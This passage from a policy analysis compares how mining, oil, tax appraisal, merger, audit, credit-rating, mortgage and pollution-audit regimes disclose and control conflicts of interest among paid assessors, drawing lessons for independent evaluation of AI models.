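The company must give the qualified person's name and relationship to the company whenever it publishes such information in writing. If it publishes test results, it must also name each laboratory and disclose any relationship with it. At certain milestones the company must file a full technical report, and every qualified person responsible for part of that report files a signed certificate. The certificate states the person's qualifications, which parts of the report they are responsible for, whether they are independent, and any prior involvement with the property. An AI evaluator under the same requirement would have to disclose having worked on the model as the developer's employee, even if they had since left.

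Other requirements cover the quality of the evidence. At least one qualified person must inspect the site, with a narrow exception for bad weather at early exploration sites. The company must explain how that person checked the data, what limited the check, and why any data went unchecked. It must also keep drill logs and laboratory certificates for seven years. A site visit wouldn't necessarily expose a fraud like Bre-X's, since a visitor can spend days on a property without drilling, but readers can at least learn from the company's explanation how far the check went.

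The qualified person can't disclaim responsibility for their own part of the report, and must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, it contains everything needed to keep it from being misleading. Regulators can require a company to correct and refile a deficient report. Under provincial securities laws, an expert who agreed to a report's publication can also be personally liable to investors for a misrepresentation in it.

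### When Canada requires an outsider

A technical report needs an independent author when a company first enters Canada's public markets, when it files a full prospectus, and when it first announces a mineral resource or reserve on an important property. It also needs one when total resources or reserves on that property change by 100% or more from the last independent report. If that report showed one million ounces, the company could announce 1.9 million in a report signed by an employee, but later raising the new figure by another 90% would require an independent author.

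A qualified person is independent if a reasonable person who knew all the facts would see nothing that could interfere with their judgement. This is a better test than asking whether the expert feels biased. A fee for the report doesn't by itself end independence, but heavy dependence on one client does. Canadian guidance gives examples of people who are not independent, including someone who earned most of their income from the company over the previous three years.

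A mining company can use its own staff for most reports if its mining revenue was at least 30 million Canadian dollars in its latest year and 90 million over three years. This makes some sense, because investors can soon check a working mine's output against earlier estimates, while an exploration company may have little to offer them except its estimate. Revenue would be a poor reason to exempt an AI developer, because selling a model doesn't test the company's judgement about rare catastrophes.

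The evidence on how well the Canadian system works comes mainly from the country's provincial and territorial regulators. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Repeal and Replacement of National Instrument 43-101* (2025) describes the qualified person as an essential gatekeeper but reports continuing problems. The regulators found inadequate disclosure of data checks at every stage of mining projects. Many qualified persons checked drilling data but not other technical data, such as data on mining methods. Early economic studies also showed significant non-compliance, and some companies that postponed a site visit never refiled the report afterwards.

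Disclosure of how experts arrived at their resource estimates has generally improved since 2020, according to the same notice. By then, Canada had required experts to be named for almost two decades. The improvement followed new professional guidance in 2019 and a published review of deficient reports in 2020, so clearer methods and closer inspection probably explain much of it. But this is the regulators' impression of the reports, and an estimate can be explained more fully and still be inaccurate.

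The proposed replacement would tighten several of these rules. Qualified persons would have to describe their data checks for each item in the report, and companies could no longer attach disclaimers to technical information in their other publications. The regulators would stop requiring reports from companies that own only a royalty on someone else's mine, because those companies' experts usually can't see the owner's data or visit the site, so their reports contain little information. An AI evaluator without adequate access could sign an equally uninformative report.

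British Columbia's securities regulator expected to publish the final replacement for National Instrument 43-101 in 2026 or 2027 (BCSC, 2025). The existing instrument applies until then, according to CIM, the Canadian mining institute that defines resources and reserves. In May 2026 the Canadian Securities Administrators were still proposing small changes to the old text, in *Proposed Amendments to National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2026).

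### The American mining rule accepts an employee

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates disclosure by listed companies, adopted its own qualified-person rules in 2018 as subpart 1300 of Regulation S-K. The SEC's *Modernization of Property Disclosures for Mining Registrants* states that the rules are meant to help investors understand a company's mining properties. Unlike Canada, the United States never requires the qualified person to be independent, according to seminar slides from SAMCODE, a South African mineral-reporting body.

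*Qualified person, technical report summary, and technical studies*, published in the eCFR, requires disclosure instead of independence. The company must state whether each qualified person is its employee. If not, it must name the person's employer and describe any affiliation that the person or the employer has with the company, or with anyone else who has an ownership, royalty or other interest in the property. A comparable AI rule would cover an evaluator's ties to the developer's investors and business partners as well as to the developer.

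An outside firm may sign the report without naming the employee who wrote it. According to SAMCODE's slides, the firm then carries the liability instead of the individual. An employee of the mining company who writes the report must personally give written consent. The rule is therefore stricter about identifying insiders than outsiders, and an investor may know which firm valued a mine but be unable to check the record of the person who did the work.

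The SEC can enforce these rules by letter before considering a lawsuit. A presentation from Missouri University of Science and Technology (2025) quotes a letter in which SEC staff told District Metals to file a qualified person's report supporting its estimate or remove the references to resources. A regulator could treat unsupported claims about AI models the same way, by telling a developer to publish the evaluation behind a claim or withdraw it. That would be much quicker than proving the claim false.

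### Shell's reserves

An oil company's proved reserves are the quantities it is reasonably certain to recover under existing economic and operating conditions. Investors watch the reserves replacement ratio, which compares the reserves a company adds with the amount it produces. A ratio below 100% means the company's reserves are shrinking.

On 9 January 2004 Shell moved 3.9 billion barrels, 20% of its proved reserves, into less certain categories. Three more cuts followed, according to an Associated Press report in Convenience Store News, *Shell to Pay $120 Million Penalty*. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Royal Dutch Petroleum Company* (2004), puts the total at 4.47 billion barrels of oil equivalent, or about 23% of the proved reserves reported for the end of 2002. Shell had reported a reserves replacement ratio of 100% for 1998 to 2002, but the corrected figure was about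 80%.

Shell's own guidelines for estimating reserves were laxer than the SEC's rules. In 1998, after its reserve replacement ratio had trailed its competitors' for several years, Shell changed its estimation method for mature fields. The change produced nearly 40% of the proved reserves it added that year. Shell's only public explanation was that "estimation methods have been refined during 1998". Investors needed to know what the figure would have been under the old method, and readers of a system card need the same information when a developer changes a test between models.

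The largest example was Gorgon, an undeveloped gas field off Australia. Shell recorded more than 550 million barrels of oil equivalent there in 1997 without a sales contract or a firm plan to develop the field. It later learned that none of its partners had recorded proved reserves in Gorgon. By December 2002 its own staff considered the entry "dodgy", but Shell kept it on the books until 2004.

Shell's reserves auditor was a retired Shell engineer who worked part-time, without staff, and checked operations worldwide. He visited each operating unit at most once every four years and reported to the managers whose work he audited. From January 1999 until September 2003, he gave no "unsatisfactory" ratings. Yet he warned more than once that the Nigerian reserves depended on optimistic forecasts, and in January 2002 he reported that Shell's practice was sometimes too lenient. Managers received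 those warnings but left the reserves in place.

Disclosing the auditor's name and qualifications would have reassured investors, because he was an experienced reservoir engineer. But they would have learned more from his working hours, his lack of staff and the name of his boss. A developer that describes its internal evaluators only as experts leaves out the same kind of information.

The companies paid a 120 million dollar penalty and committed another 5 million to a compliance programme, according to the SEC's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company and the "Shell" Transport and Trading Company, P.L.C* (2004). They also paid 17 million pounds to the British regulator. They settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. Shell had just reported a quarterly profit of 4 billion dollars, so the American penalty equalled less than three days' profit. The SEC later began distributing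 about 113.5 million dollars to more than 84,000 investors, according to NYU SEED, a database of SEC cases.

The boards also obtained the resignations of the group's chairman and its head of exploration and production. Oil & Gas Journal's *Regulatory rulings on Shell’s reserves* (2006) reported that Shell's most senior managers were later exonerated, and called the civil penalty for market abuse relatively light. Shell's own reforms addressed the failed check more directly. The company gave the auditor more resources and outside experts, arranged annual audits of every major unit, and moved the auditor's job into the internal audit department, with direct access to the board's audit committee.

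### What oil companies must now disclose

The SEC later rewrote its oil and gas rules, starting with annual reports for years ending on or after 31 December 2009. Item 1202 of Regulation S-K, in eCFR's *Disclosure of reserves*, requires a company to describe its internal controls over reserve estimates and give the qualifications of the technical person chiefly responsible for overseeing the estimates. The company doesn't have to name that person or say whether they are independent. Some companies do more, such as Kosmos Energy, which names the person at its outside engineering firm who was responsible for the estimates.

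If a company says that a third party prepared or audited its reserves estimates, or reviewed its process, it must file the third party's report. A report on the estimates must state its purpose and whom the third party prepared it for, so investors know who commissioned the work. It must also give the share of total reserves it covers, so investors can tell an audit of 20% of a company's reserves from an audit of all of them. The report must include the data and methods used, the conclusions, and the third party's signature.

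A similar rule for AI would require a developer that cited an outside evaluator in a system card to publish the evaluator's own report, so that readers could check the developer's summary against it. But Item 1202 requires a company to file a third party's report only if the company mentions the third party, so a company that receives an unwelcome review can avoid filing it by not mentioning the reviewer. An AI rule copied from Item 1202 would do little to prevent selective reporting unless it also required developers to list every outside assessment.

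The reform also makes companies report what became of their earlier estimates. Proved undeveloped reserves are quantities that a company expects to recover only after drilling new wells or making other large investments. The SEC's release in the Federal Register (2009) requires companies to disclose each year how much of these reserves they have developed, and to explain why any large concentration of them has stayed undeveloped for five years or more. The SEC preferred this to asking for future plans, which could encourage exaggeration. A company with a field like Gorgon would eventually have to explain the delay publicly, whoever had made the estimate.

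Comparing the number of write-downs before and after 2009 wouldn't show how well the disclosures work. The same reform gave companies more freedom to classify reserves as proved, as the law firm Davis Polk noted, and oil prices also affect which reserves are worth recovering. Fewer write-downs could therefore result from better estimates, looser definitions or higher prices.

### Appraisals of donated property

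Americans who give property to charity can often deduct its market value from their taxable income, so a high appraisal benefits them and reduces the government's tax revenue. The charity has little reason to object, because it receives the same painting or piece of land whatever value the donor claims.

For most property other than listed shares, a donor claiming a deduction above 5,000 dollars needs an appraisal by a qualified appraiser. The donor reports it on Form 8283 and attaches the full appraisal if the deduction exceeds 500,000 dollars. The appraiser signs a declaration on the form acknowledging that a penalty may follow if the appraisal leads to a seriously wrong valuation. The charity signs only to confirm that it received the property, and the form states that this doesn't endorse the value. System cards could likewise distinguish advice from endorsement.

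Treasury regulations bar any fee based on the appraised value, including one that depends on how much of the deduction the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allows. They also disqualify the donor, the charity, and their employees and spouses from doing the appraisal. They disqualify an outside appraiser whom the donor or charity uses regularly, unless that appraiser does most of their appraisals that year for other people. Like the Canadian guidance on income, this last rule sets a numerical threshold for dependence, which AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts doesn't do.

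A taxpayer who claims a value at least 150% of the correct one can owe a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, rising to 40% if the claimed value is at least 200% of the correct one. Minimum amounts and some defences apply. The appraiser's penalty is the greater of 1,000 dollars and 10% of the unpaid tax, but it can't exceed 125% of what the appraiser earned from the appraisal. An appraiser who can show that the value was more likely than not correct owes no penalty.

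This ceiling makes the penalty weak. Suppose an appraiser charges 10,000 dollars for a valuation that costs the government a million dollars in tax. Ten per cent of the unpaid tax would be 100,000 dollars, but the ceiling reduces the penalty to 12,500. If the chance of having to pay it is below 80%, the expected penalty is less than the fee. The IRS can also bar an appraiser from its proceedings, and other penalties may apply, so the overall deterrent is stronger than this penalty alone. But a law that held AI evaluators liable up to a small multiple of their fee would have the same weakness, and would have no effect on unpaid evaluators.

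Tax law also provides a later check on the appraisal. If the charity disposes of the property within three years, it generally has to tell the IRS how much it received, so a painting appraised at $100,000 that sells for $20,000 a year later will attract attention.

### Conservation easements

A conservation easement permanently restricts how a piece of land may be developed. The owner keeps the land, gives the easement to a charity or public body, and usually deducts the resulting fall in the land's value from taxable income. The recipient is meant to hold the easement permanently, so there is normally no sale price to compare with the appraisal. The appraiser estimates what the land would be worth with and without the restriction. An appraiser who assumes that a wooded plot could have become a quarry or a housing estate can multiply the deduction.

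Promoters turned easement donations into an investment product. They sold investors shares in a partnership that owned land, and the partnership donated an easement and passed the deduction on to them. People had a reason to invest because an inflated appraisal made the tax savings larger than the amount they paid. For example, an investor who paid 100,000 dollars and received a deduction of 450,000 would save 166,500 dollars in tax at the top federal rate of 37%, for a profit of 66,500 dollars without building anything.

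All the rules on appraisers applied to these deals. A named appraiser signed the form, and the fee couldn't depend on the value. In December 2016 the IRS also required participants and advisers to report deals marketed with deductions of at least two and a half times the investment. A bipartisan Senate Finance Committee investigation found in 2020 that promoters had kept selling them. The signed appraisals helped the government identify who was responsible, and in 2018 the Justice Department sued several promoters and an appraiser. But the IRS had to challenge each valuation after the investor had claimed the deduction, often against an expert prepared to defend it.

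Disclosure was also weak here because the people who saw the appraisal first had no reason to object. The investors wanted a high value, the promoter was selling one, and the charity lost nothing by it. Some readers of an inflated AI benchmark score, such as customers and rival developers, have more reason to question it. Very few readers may have reason to question a reassuring test of biological risk, since most of the people in danger are not buying the model.

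In December 2022, Congress denied the whole deduction to partnerships that claimed more than two and a half times their partners' basis, which is roughly what the partners had paid for their share of the land. The rule exempts family partnerships, land held for at least three years and some historic buildings. At a 37% tax rate, a deduction has to exceed about 2.7 times the investment before the federal tax saving covers it, so the limit removed most of the profit from the typical scheme.

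The limit uses a recorded purchase price, so the IRS doesn't have to prove that the appraiser was wrong. Because the rule is simple, it can also deny a deduction for land that did rise sharply in value. There is no comparable recorded figure for how dangerous an AI model is, but a regulator could still limit what developers may do based on assessments they commission themselves. For example, it could refuse to let a developer drop a safeguard based only on the developer's own test.

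### Fairness opinions in mergers

When a company's board considers a merger, it often asks an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter stating whether the price is fair to shareholders from a financial point of view. The same bank may be advising on the deal and may collect most of its fee only if the deal goes through, which gives it a reason to find the price fair. A bank working for the seller therefore benefits from a low valuation of the company, which makes the offer look generous, while a bank working for the buyer benefits from a high one.

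FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body, has a disclosure rule for fairness opinions. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 4 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2007) approved it more than two years after the first filing. The current version, FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions*, applies when the bank has reason to know that public shareholders will see the opinion or a description of it. The bank must disclose whether it advised any party to the deal and whether its pay for the advice or the opinion depends on the deal closing. It must also disclose any other significant payment that depends on the deal closing.

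The rule also covers material paid relationships with the parties from the past two years, and future ones that both sides understand to be under consideration. A bank that expects to arrange the merged company's next loan can't leave this out just because nobody has signed the contract. AI evaluators who are discussing a job or another assessment with the developer are in much the same position. The remaining disclosures, listed by the exam-preparation site CertFuel, concern whether the bank verified the information it received, whether a committee approved the opinion, and how insiders' pay compares with what shareholders get.

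The bank has to say that its pay is contingent on the merger succeeding, but the clause on advisory pay doesn't expressly require the amount. A bank that would earn 200,000 dollars can use the same words as one that would earn 20 million. AI disclosures would be more useful if they stated how much the evaluator is paid, or at least what share of its income the payment makes up.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a bank that breaks the disclosure rule, but a bank that discloses its contingent fee may keep it. Shareholders can then take the fee into account when they vote on the merger. It is hard to tell whether the rule makes fairness opinions more accurate, because nobody can observe what the target would have been worth alone once the companies have merged. A higher rival bid sometimes shows that the first price was too low, but most deals don't attract a rival bid.

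### What these rules share, and what AI assessment lacks

Five safeguards recur in these fields, although none of the regimes has all of them in a strong form.

| Field | Named individual | Stated tie | Signature with liability | Common method | Later check against facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian mining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Standard categories of resources and reserves | Production, if the mine opens |
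| US mining | Optional if an outside firm signs | Yes | Yes, by the person or the firm | Standard categories and study requirements | Production, if the mine opens |
| US oil and gas | No, only qualifications | Partly, through any outside report the company must file | An outside firm signs any such report | SEC definition of proved reserves | Production and yearly reports on undeveloped reserves |
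| Donated property | Yes | The rules ban many ties instead | Yes | Market value under accepted appraisal standards | Price if the charity soon sells |
| Fairness opinions | No, the bank gives the opinion | Yes | The bank faces FINRA discipline | No single method | Occasionally, a rival bid |
| AI model assessments under US state laws | No | No | Not for the evaluator | No | No |

The last row leaves out the Illinois compliance audits, which need not test a model, and anything that evaluators disclose voluntarily under AEF-1.

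Teams often carry out AI assessments, so naming one person could misrepresent who did what. In Canadian technical reports on mining projects, a geologist may estimate the ore while an engineer designs the mine, so each certifies only their own part. An AI report could similarly identify who designed the test, who scored the answers and who drew the conclusion. This would tell readers more than a list of authors would, and would show which of these people had a tie to the developer.

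Personal liability would be harder to apply to AI evaluators. The field is so small that the threat of a large lawsuit could drive away the evaluators who make developers most uncomfortable. The Canadian certificate sets a more manageable standard because the expert vouches for completeness only to the best of their knowledge. An AI evaluator could certify that the report describes the access they received and includes every relevant result. They would then face a penalty for certifying falsely, but not for an honest failure to find a weakness.

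Names and signatures on AI assessments would be more useful if evaluators shared a common method, because a signature commits them to very little when there is no shared standard to break. Mining rules tie particular words to the strength of the evidence. A company may call a mineral resource inferred, indicated or measured, in order of rising confidence, and Canada forbids it to add inferred resources to the others. The American rules also require capital and operating cost estimates to be accurate to within about 25% in a preliminary feasibility study and 15% in a full one. AI developers can use "low risk" whether the conclusion is based on a multiple-choice test or a long laboratory study.

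The hardest safeguard to reproduce is checking an assessment against later evidence. SEC staff guidance says that proved reserves should be much more likely to rise than fall as new data arrive, so a company whose estimates keep falling is probably being too optimistic. Claims about AI safeguards allow a similar comparison. If a system card says that testers found no universal jailbreak, the next card could report whether anyone has found one since, and how long it took. A claim that a model wouldn't help someone build a biological weapon may be impossible to check this way until the harm occurs, so its credibility depends most on who made the assessment and what access they had.

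## How other sectors changed who chooses and pays the assessor

The disclosure rules for mines, oil fields, donated property and mergers mostly let the owner choose and pay the valuer. Lawmakers or researchers tried to change that arrangement in four other fields. American companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of outside directors hires the auditor and a separate body inspects its work. Bond issuers still choose and pay rating agencies, although the US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign them for some securities. Mortgage lenders had to keep staff who earn money from loans away from the appraisers. The clearest results come from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers stopped polluting factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, had other experts check the auditors' readings, and measured the effect on pollution.

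### Company audits after Enron

A listed company has to pay an outside firm to audit its accounts. Until 2002, American accountants largely regulated their own profession, and an audit firm could also sell consulting to the companies it audited. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits.

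*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), which proposes a pooled fund for AI evaluators, argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The size of the fees makes this plausible. But Andersen would have had a strong reason to keep Enron happy even without the consulting work, because almost half the fees came from the audit itself.

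Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems and several other services, so that they don't check their own firm's work. It also gives an audit committee of independent directors the power to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. Before that, the managers whose accounts were being examined often decided whether the auditor kept the job. The committee is a better judge of the auditor than managers were, but its members still sit on the audited company's board and may also want to avoid a scandal.

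The partners who lead and review an audit must hand it over after five years, but their firm can keep the client indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, which Congress did not adopt (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the main paper on the Gujarat experiment). SEC rules from 2003 also make companies publish what they pay their auditor, divided into audit, audit-related, tax and other fees, so investors can see how much of that money is for work other than the audit.

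The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The act set inspections every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the rest. A levy on listed companies, based mainly on their market value, funds most of the board's work. Companies therefore pay for the inspectors but cannot choose them, negotiate their fee or stop paying after a bad report.

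The public sees only part of what the inspectors find. The PCAOB's reports describe deficient audits without naming the client, and criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes them within a year. Confidentiality may make firms more cooperative, but investors who read about a deficient audit can't tell whether it was the audit of a company they had invested in.

Since 2017, investors have been able to look up who did an audit. The audit firm files Form AP with the PCAOB, naming the partner in charge and every other accounting firm that performed at least 5% of the audit hours. An investor can check which other companies the partner audits and whether any of them had to correct their accounts. The list of firms matters because a large auditor may leave much of the work on a multinational company to firms abroad. An AI evaluator that subcontracts the laboratory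 part of a biological test could disclose the subcontractor in the same way.

It is hard to tell how much each of these rules has improved audits, because the limits on consulting, the audit committees and the inspections all arrived within a few years of each other, just after every other audit firm had seen Andersen collapse in a scandal. *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, a post on the finance blog Money and Banking, says the limits on consulting seem to be working so far. Duflo and colleagues, writing eleven years after the act, did not count it as a fundamental change in auditors' incentives, and they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had achieved one.

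### How issuers came to pay for credit ratings

Investors got no better warning from Enron's credit ratings than from its accounts. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. According to *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, the three largest agencies kept Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers at investment grade, the label for relatively safe debt, until days before each went bankrupt. All three agencies charge the borrowers they rate.

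Investors used to pay for credit ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed for corporate bonds in July 1974. A common explanation for the change is that cheap photocopying let many investors share a rating that one of them had bought. The four-year gap between the two agencies' switches made it possible to study what difference the payer made.

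Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. An improvement in the bonds can't easily explain this, since it should have affected both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality.

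In a 2011 summary of the paper, which covers bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a full category and leaving the rest unchanged. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices, which implies a bond of about $51 million. The saving on a single bond was small, but it recurred every year and came at the expense of investors who relied on the rating.

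The comparison shows that the payer affected the ratings, but not which ratings were right. S&P might have been too strict when investors paid, or issuers might have given it better information once they became clients. Better information wouldn't obviously raise ratings only where the fees or the stakes were high, so bias seems the more likely explanation. Comparing the ratings with later defaults would be a more direct test.

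Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found a wider gap between their ratings of the same company when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency, one that first rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of other debt, and one that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team, which was less involved in winning business, judged more accurately, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

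### Rating shopping and the rules against it

An issuer shops for a rating by showing a planned security to several agencies, hearing roughly how each would rate it, and hiring the most favourable. Investors see the published rating but not the stricter opinions the issuer turned down. Shopping is easiest with CDOs and similar products, because the issuer can keep adjusting the pool of debt until an agency agrees to the rating it wants. By June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the CDO tranches, or slices, issued between 2005 and 2007 that it had first rated AAA, the highest grade, and had cut 80% to below investment grade. The collapse in house prices explains some of these downgrades, but agencies had given their top rating to securities that could not survive it.

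In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront. Agencies had usually earned their fee only if the issuer used the rating, so a strict preliminary opinion could leave them unpaid. The agencies also agreed to disclose which mortgage securities they had reviewed, so that investors could see when an issuer had consulted one agency and then gone to another. A similar list of every evaluator approached for an AI assessment would expose evaluator shopping. These changes don't remove the conflict of interest, because issuers may not consult an agency known for strictness next time.

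The SEC's Rule 17g-5 bars a credit rating agency from rating a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. When an issuer hires an agency to rate a structured product such as a CDO, the rule also gives other agencies access to the information the issuer supplies, so that they can publish unrequested ratings. These would make an inflated rating easier to expose, but the agencies that publish them receive no fee from the issuer and may hope to win its business later.

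Of the rules in these four fields, Rule 17g-7 is the closest to the disclosure duty proposed for AI. The agency has to publish a form with each rating, so investors don't have to look up its general policy. The form explains the agency's method and the limits of its data, and states whether the issuer or another interested party paid for the rating and whether the agency sold that party other services in the previous year. Someone responsible for the rating must also sign a statement that other business didn't influence it. Because issuers pay for most ratings, knowing who paid hardly helps an investor choose between them. That information would be more useful for AI assessments, whose funding varies much more.

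Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change in an amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial regulation law. A board under the SEC, rather than the issuer, would have chosen the agency that gave each new structured product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for the rating. The Senate passed the amendment 64 to 35, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with an instruction to the SEC to study the idea and decide whether such a system was necessary. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never created the board.

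Opponents feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement, and that agencies would have less reason to improve if they got work regardless of quality. The board could have addressed the second concern by giving more work to the agencies with the best records, but those records would have been hard to judge because good and bad agencies can look much the same until a recession. An AI regulator that assigned evaluators would have even less evidence for comparing their judgements about rare catastrophes.

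Having investors pay doesn't guarantee neutral ratings either. An investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating, and one betting against it benefits from a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings favoured the client's position. This bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny seems to have acted as a check. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. If the finding holds, insurers or customers who paid for AI evaluations could also bias the results, though perhaps in another direction.

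Critics of the issuer-pays model may also overestimate how much payment contributes to inaccurate ratings. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (stories.finance) points out that S&P kept inflated ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2007 to 2009, when hardly anyone was issuing new ones and there was little business to win. The article attributes this to a lack of skill. It goes too far in calling that the only possible explanation, since an agency may also avoid downgrades because they amount to admitting a mistake. Still, separating an assessor from the party that pays it won't make the assessor competent.

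### Mortgage appraisals before 2009

A mortgage lender asks for an appraisal to check that a house is worth enough to cover the loan if the borrower stops paying. Before the reform, appraisers rarely valued a house at less than the buyer had agreed to pay. *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) cites a study by Cho and Megbolugbe of loans that the mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 1993. More than 65% of the appraisals were above the purchase price, about 30% were equal to it, and 5% were below.

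Those figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a low appraisal can stop a sale and so never appear in a database of completed loans. Even in Ding and Nakamura's records, which included rejected applications, only 4% to 6% of appraisals fell below the agreed price in 2006 and 2007.

Appraisers had a good reason to avoid low values. Lenders measure a loan against the appraisal or the price, whichever is lower. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 for a home and wants to borrow $320,000, or 80% of the price. If the home is appraised at $420,000, the loan still counts as 80%, but if it is appraised at $380,000, the loan counts as 84%, and the lender may ask for a larger deposit or refuse the loan. The buyer, the seller and the estate agent all want the sale to go through, and so does a lender that plans to sell the loan.

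Some lenders also pressed directly for high valuations. Washington Mutual, a large bank, did so between July 2006 and April 2007 with eAppraiseIT, an appraisal management company that found and paid appraisers for lenders. eAppraiseIT drew up a list of "proven" appraisers whom the bank accepted. New York's attorney general sued over the arrangement in November 2007.

### What the Home Valuation Code changed

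The case led to the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, an agreement between the attorney general, a federal housing regulator, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders. It took effect on 1 May 2009. The code was not a federal regulation, and the main federal bank regulators opposed it. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for about 69% of new mortgages in 2009, so a lender that broke the code would have lost its main buyers.

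Under the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, only the lender or someone it authorised could choose and pay the appraiser. The lender also had to keep its loan sales staff separate from the appraisal process and limit what they said to appraisers. Nobody with an interest in the loan could try to influence the value, and borrowers had to receive a copy of the appraisal before closing. The lender still commissioned the appraisal, but its employees who earned money from completed loans no longer controlled it. The Dodd-Frank Act ended the code in 2010 but wrote several of its provisions into law. An AI developer could similarly keep its product team from choosing or instructing evaluators.

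To measure the effect, Ding and Nakamura compared homes likely to come under the code with more expensive homes. Homes in the first group were cheap enough for a typical buyer to use a loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could purchase. The study covered the six months before and after the reform, leaving out April and May 2009, when lenders were adjusting to it.

| Appraisal compared with the agreed price | Covered homes, before | Covered homes, after | More expensive homes, before | More expensive homes, after |
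|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below | 11.0% | 15.2% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Exactly equal | 34.7% | 36.1% | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Up to 5% above | 40.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| More than 5% above | 13.6% | 9.3% | 15.7% | 11.9% |

Low appraisals became more common in both groups, probably in large part because of the troubled housing market, but their share rose by 1.5 percentage points more among homes covered by the code. After adjusting for lenders, cities and local market conditions, Ding and Nakamura estimated the code's effect at 2.1 points. The effect was larger, at 4.7 points, in the four states that the housing crash hit hardest. The share of very high appraisals also fell by an extra 1.2 points, although the evidence for this is weaker.

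These estimates are probably too low because the code also covered many loans in the comparison group of more expensive homes. Many buyers in that group made large deposits, and only about 24% of the group's mortgage-financed purchases used a loan too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

Even so, about 85% of appraisals of homes covered by the code still met or exceeded the agreed price after the reform, and more than a third matched it exactly. The code reduced the pressure on appraisers, but they still knew the price before they started, and a low value could still endanger the sale. An AI evaluator who knows which threshold a developer hopes to stay below is in a similar position, regardless of who pays for the evaluation.

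### Side effects of the code

The code also made loans harder to get. Lenders rejected fewer applications overall after 2009, but the decline was smaller for covered loans. Ding and Nakamura estimate that the code raised the chance of rejection for insufficient collateral by 1.2 percentage points over six months, compared with a starting rate of about 3.2% for covered loans. The effect was 0.5 points over twelve months, perhaps because lenders had adjusted. In a falling market, refused mortgages may have pushed prices down further.

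Whether these refusals were mistakes depends on what the houses were really worth. A low appraisal may have protected a buyer from overpaying, or a nervous appraiser may have relied too much on nearby forced sales. Ding and Nakamura compared appraisals with agreed prices rather than true values, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Independent AI evaluators could also become too cautious, which would hurt developers that had to delay safe models.

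The code led more lenders to use appraisal management companies, a change its drafters may not have wanted. Using one was an easy way for lenders to show that their sales staff weren't involved. In Ding and Nakamura's data, the share of appraisals going through these companies rose from about 4.5% in the second quarter of 2009 to more than 47.6% at the end of 2011. The companies usually paid appraisers less and sometimes sent them to areas they didn't know well. They also depended on lenders for repeat business, as eAppraiseIT had done.

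Appraisals that lenders ordered directly were between 2.5 and 7.4 percentage points less likely to fall below the agreed price than those ordered through a management company. This could mean that management companies made appraisers more independent or that their appraisers did poorer work. The evidence of a benefit is better for refinancing, where there is no new sale price for an appraiser to match. Ding and Nakamura cite a study by Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao, who found that the upward bias in refinancing appraisals shrank after the code.

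### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, when the state's High Court introduced the system. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

The court had tried to control this conflict of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. The regulator received every report and knew who had written it and who had paid for it. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed the results were unreliable, and the regulator mostly reviewed them as a formality.

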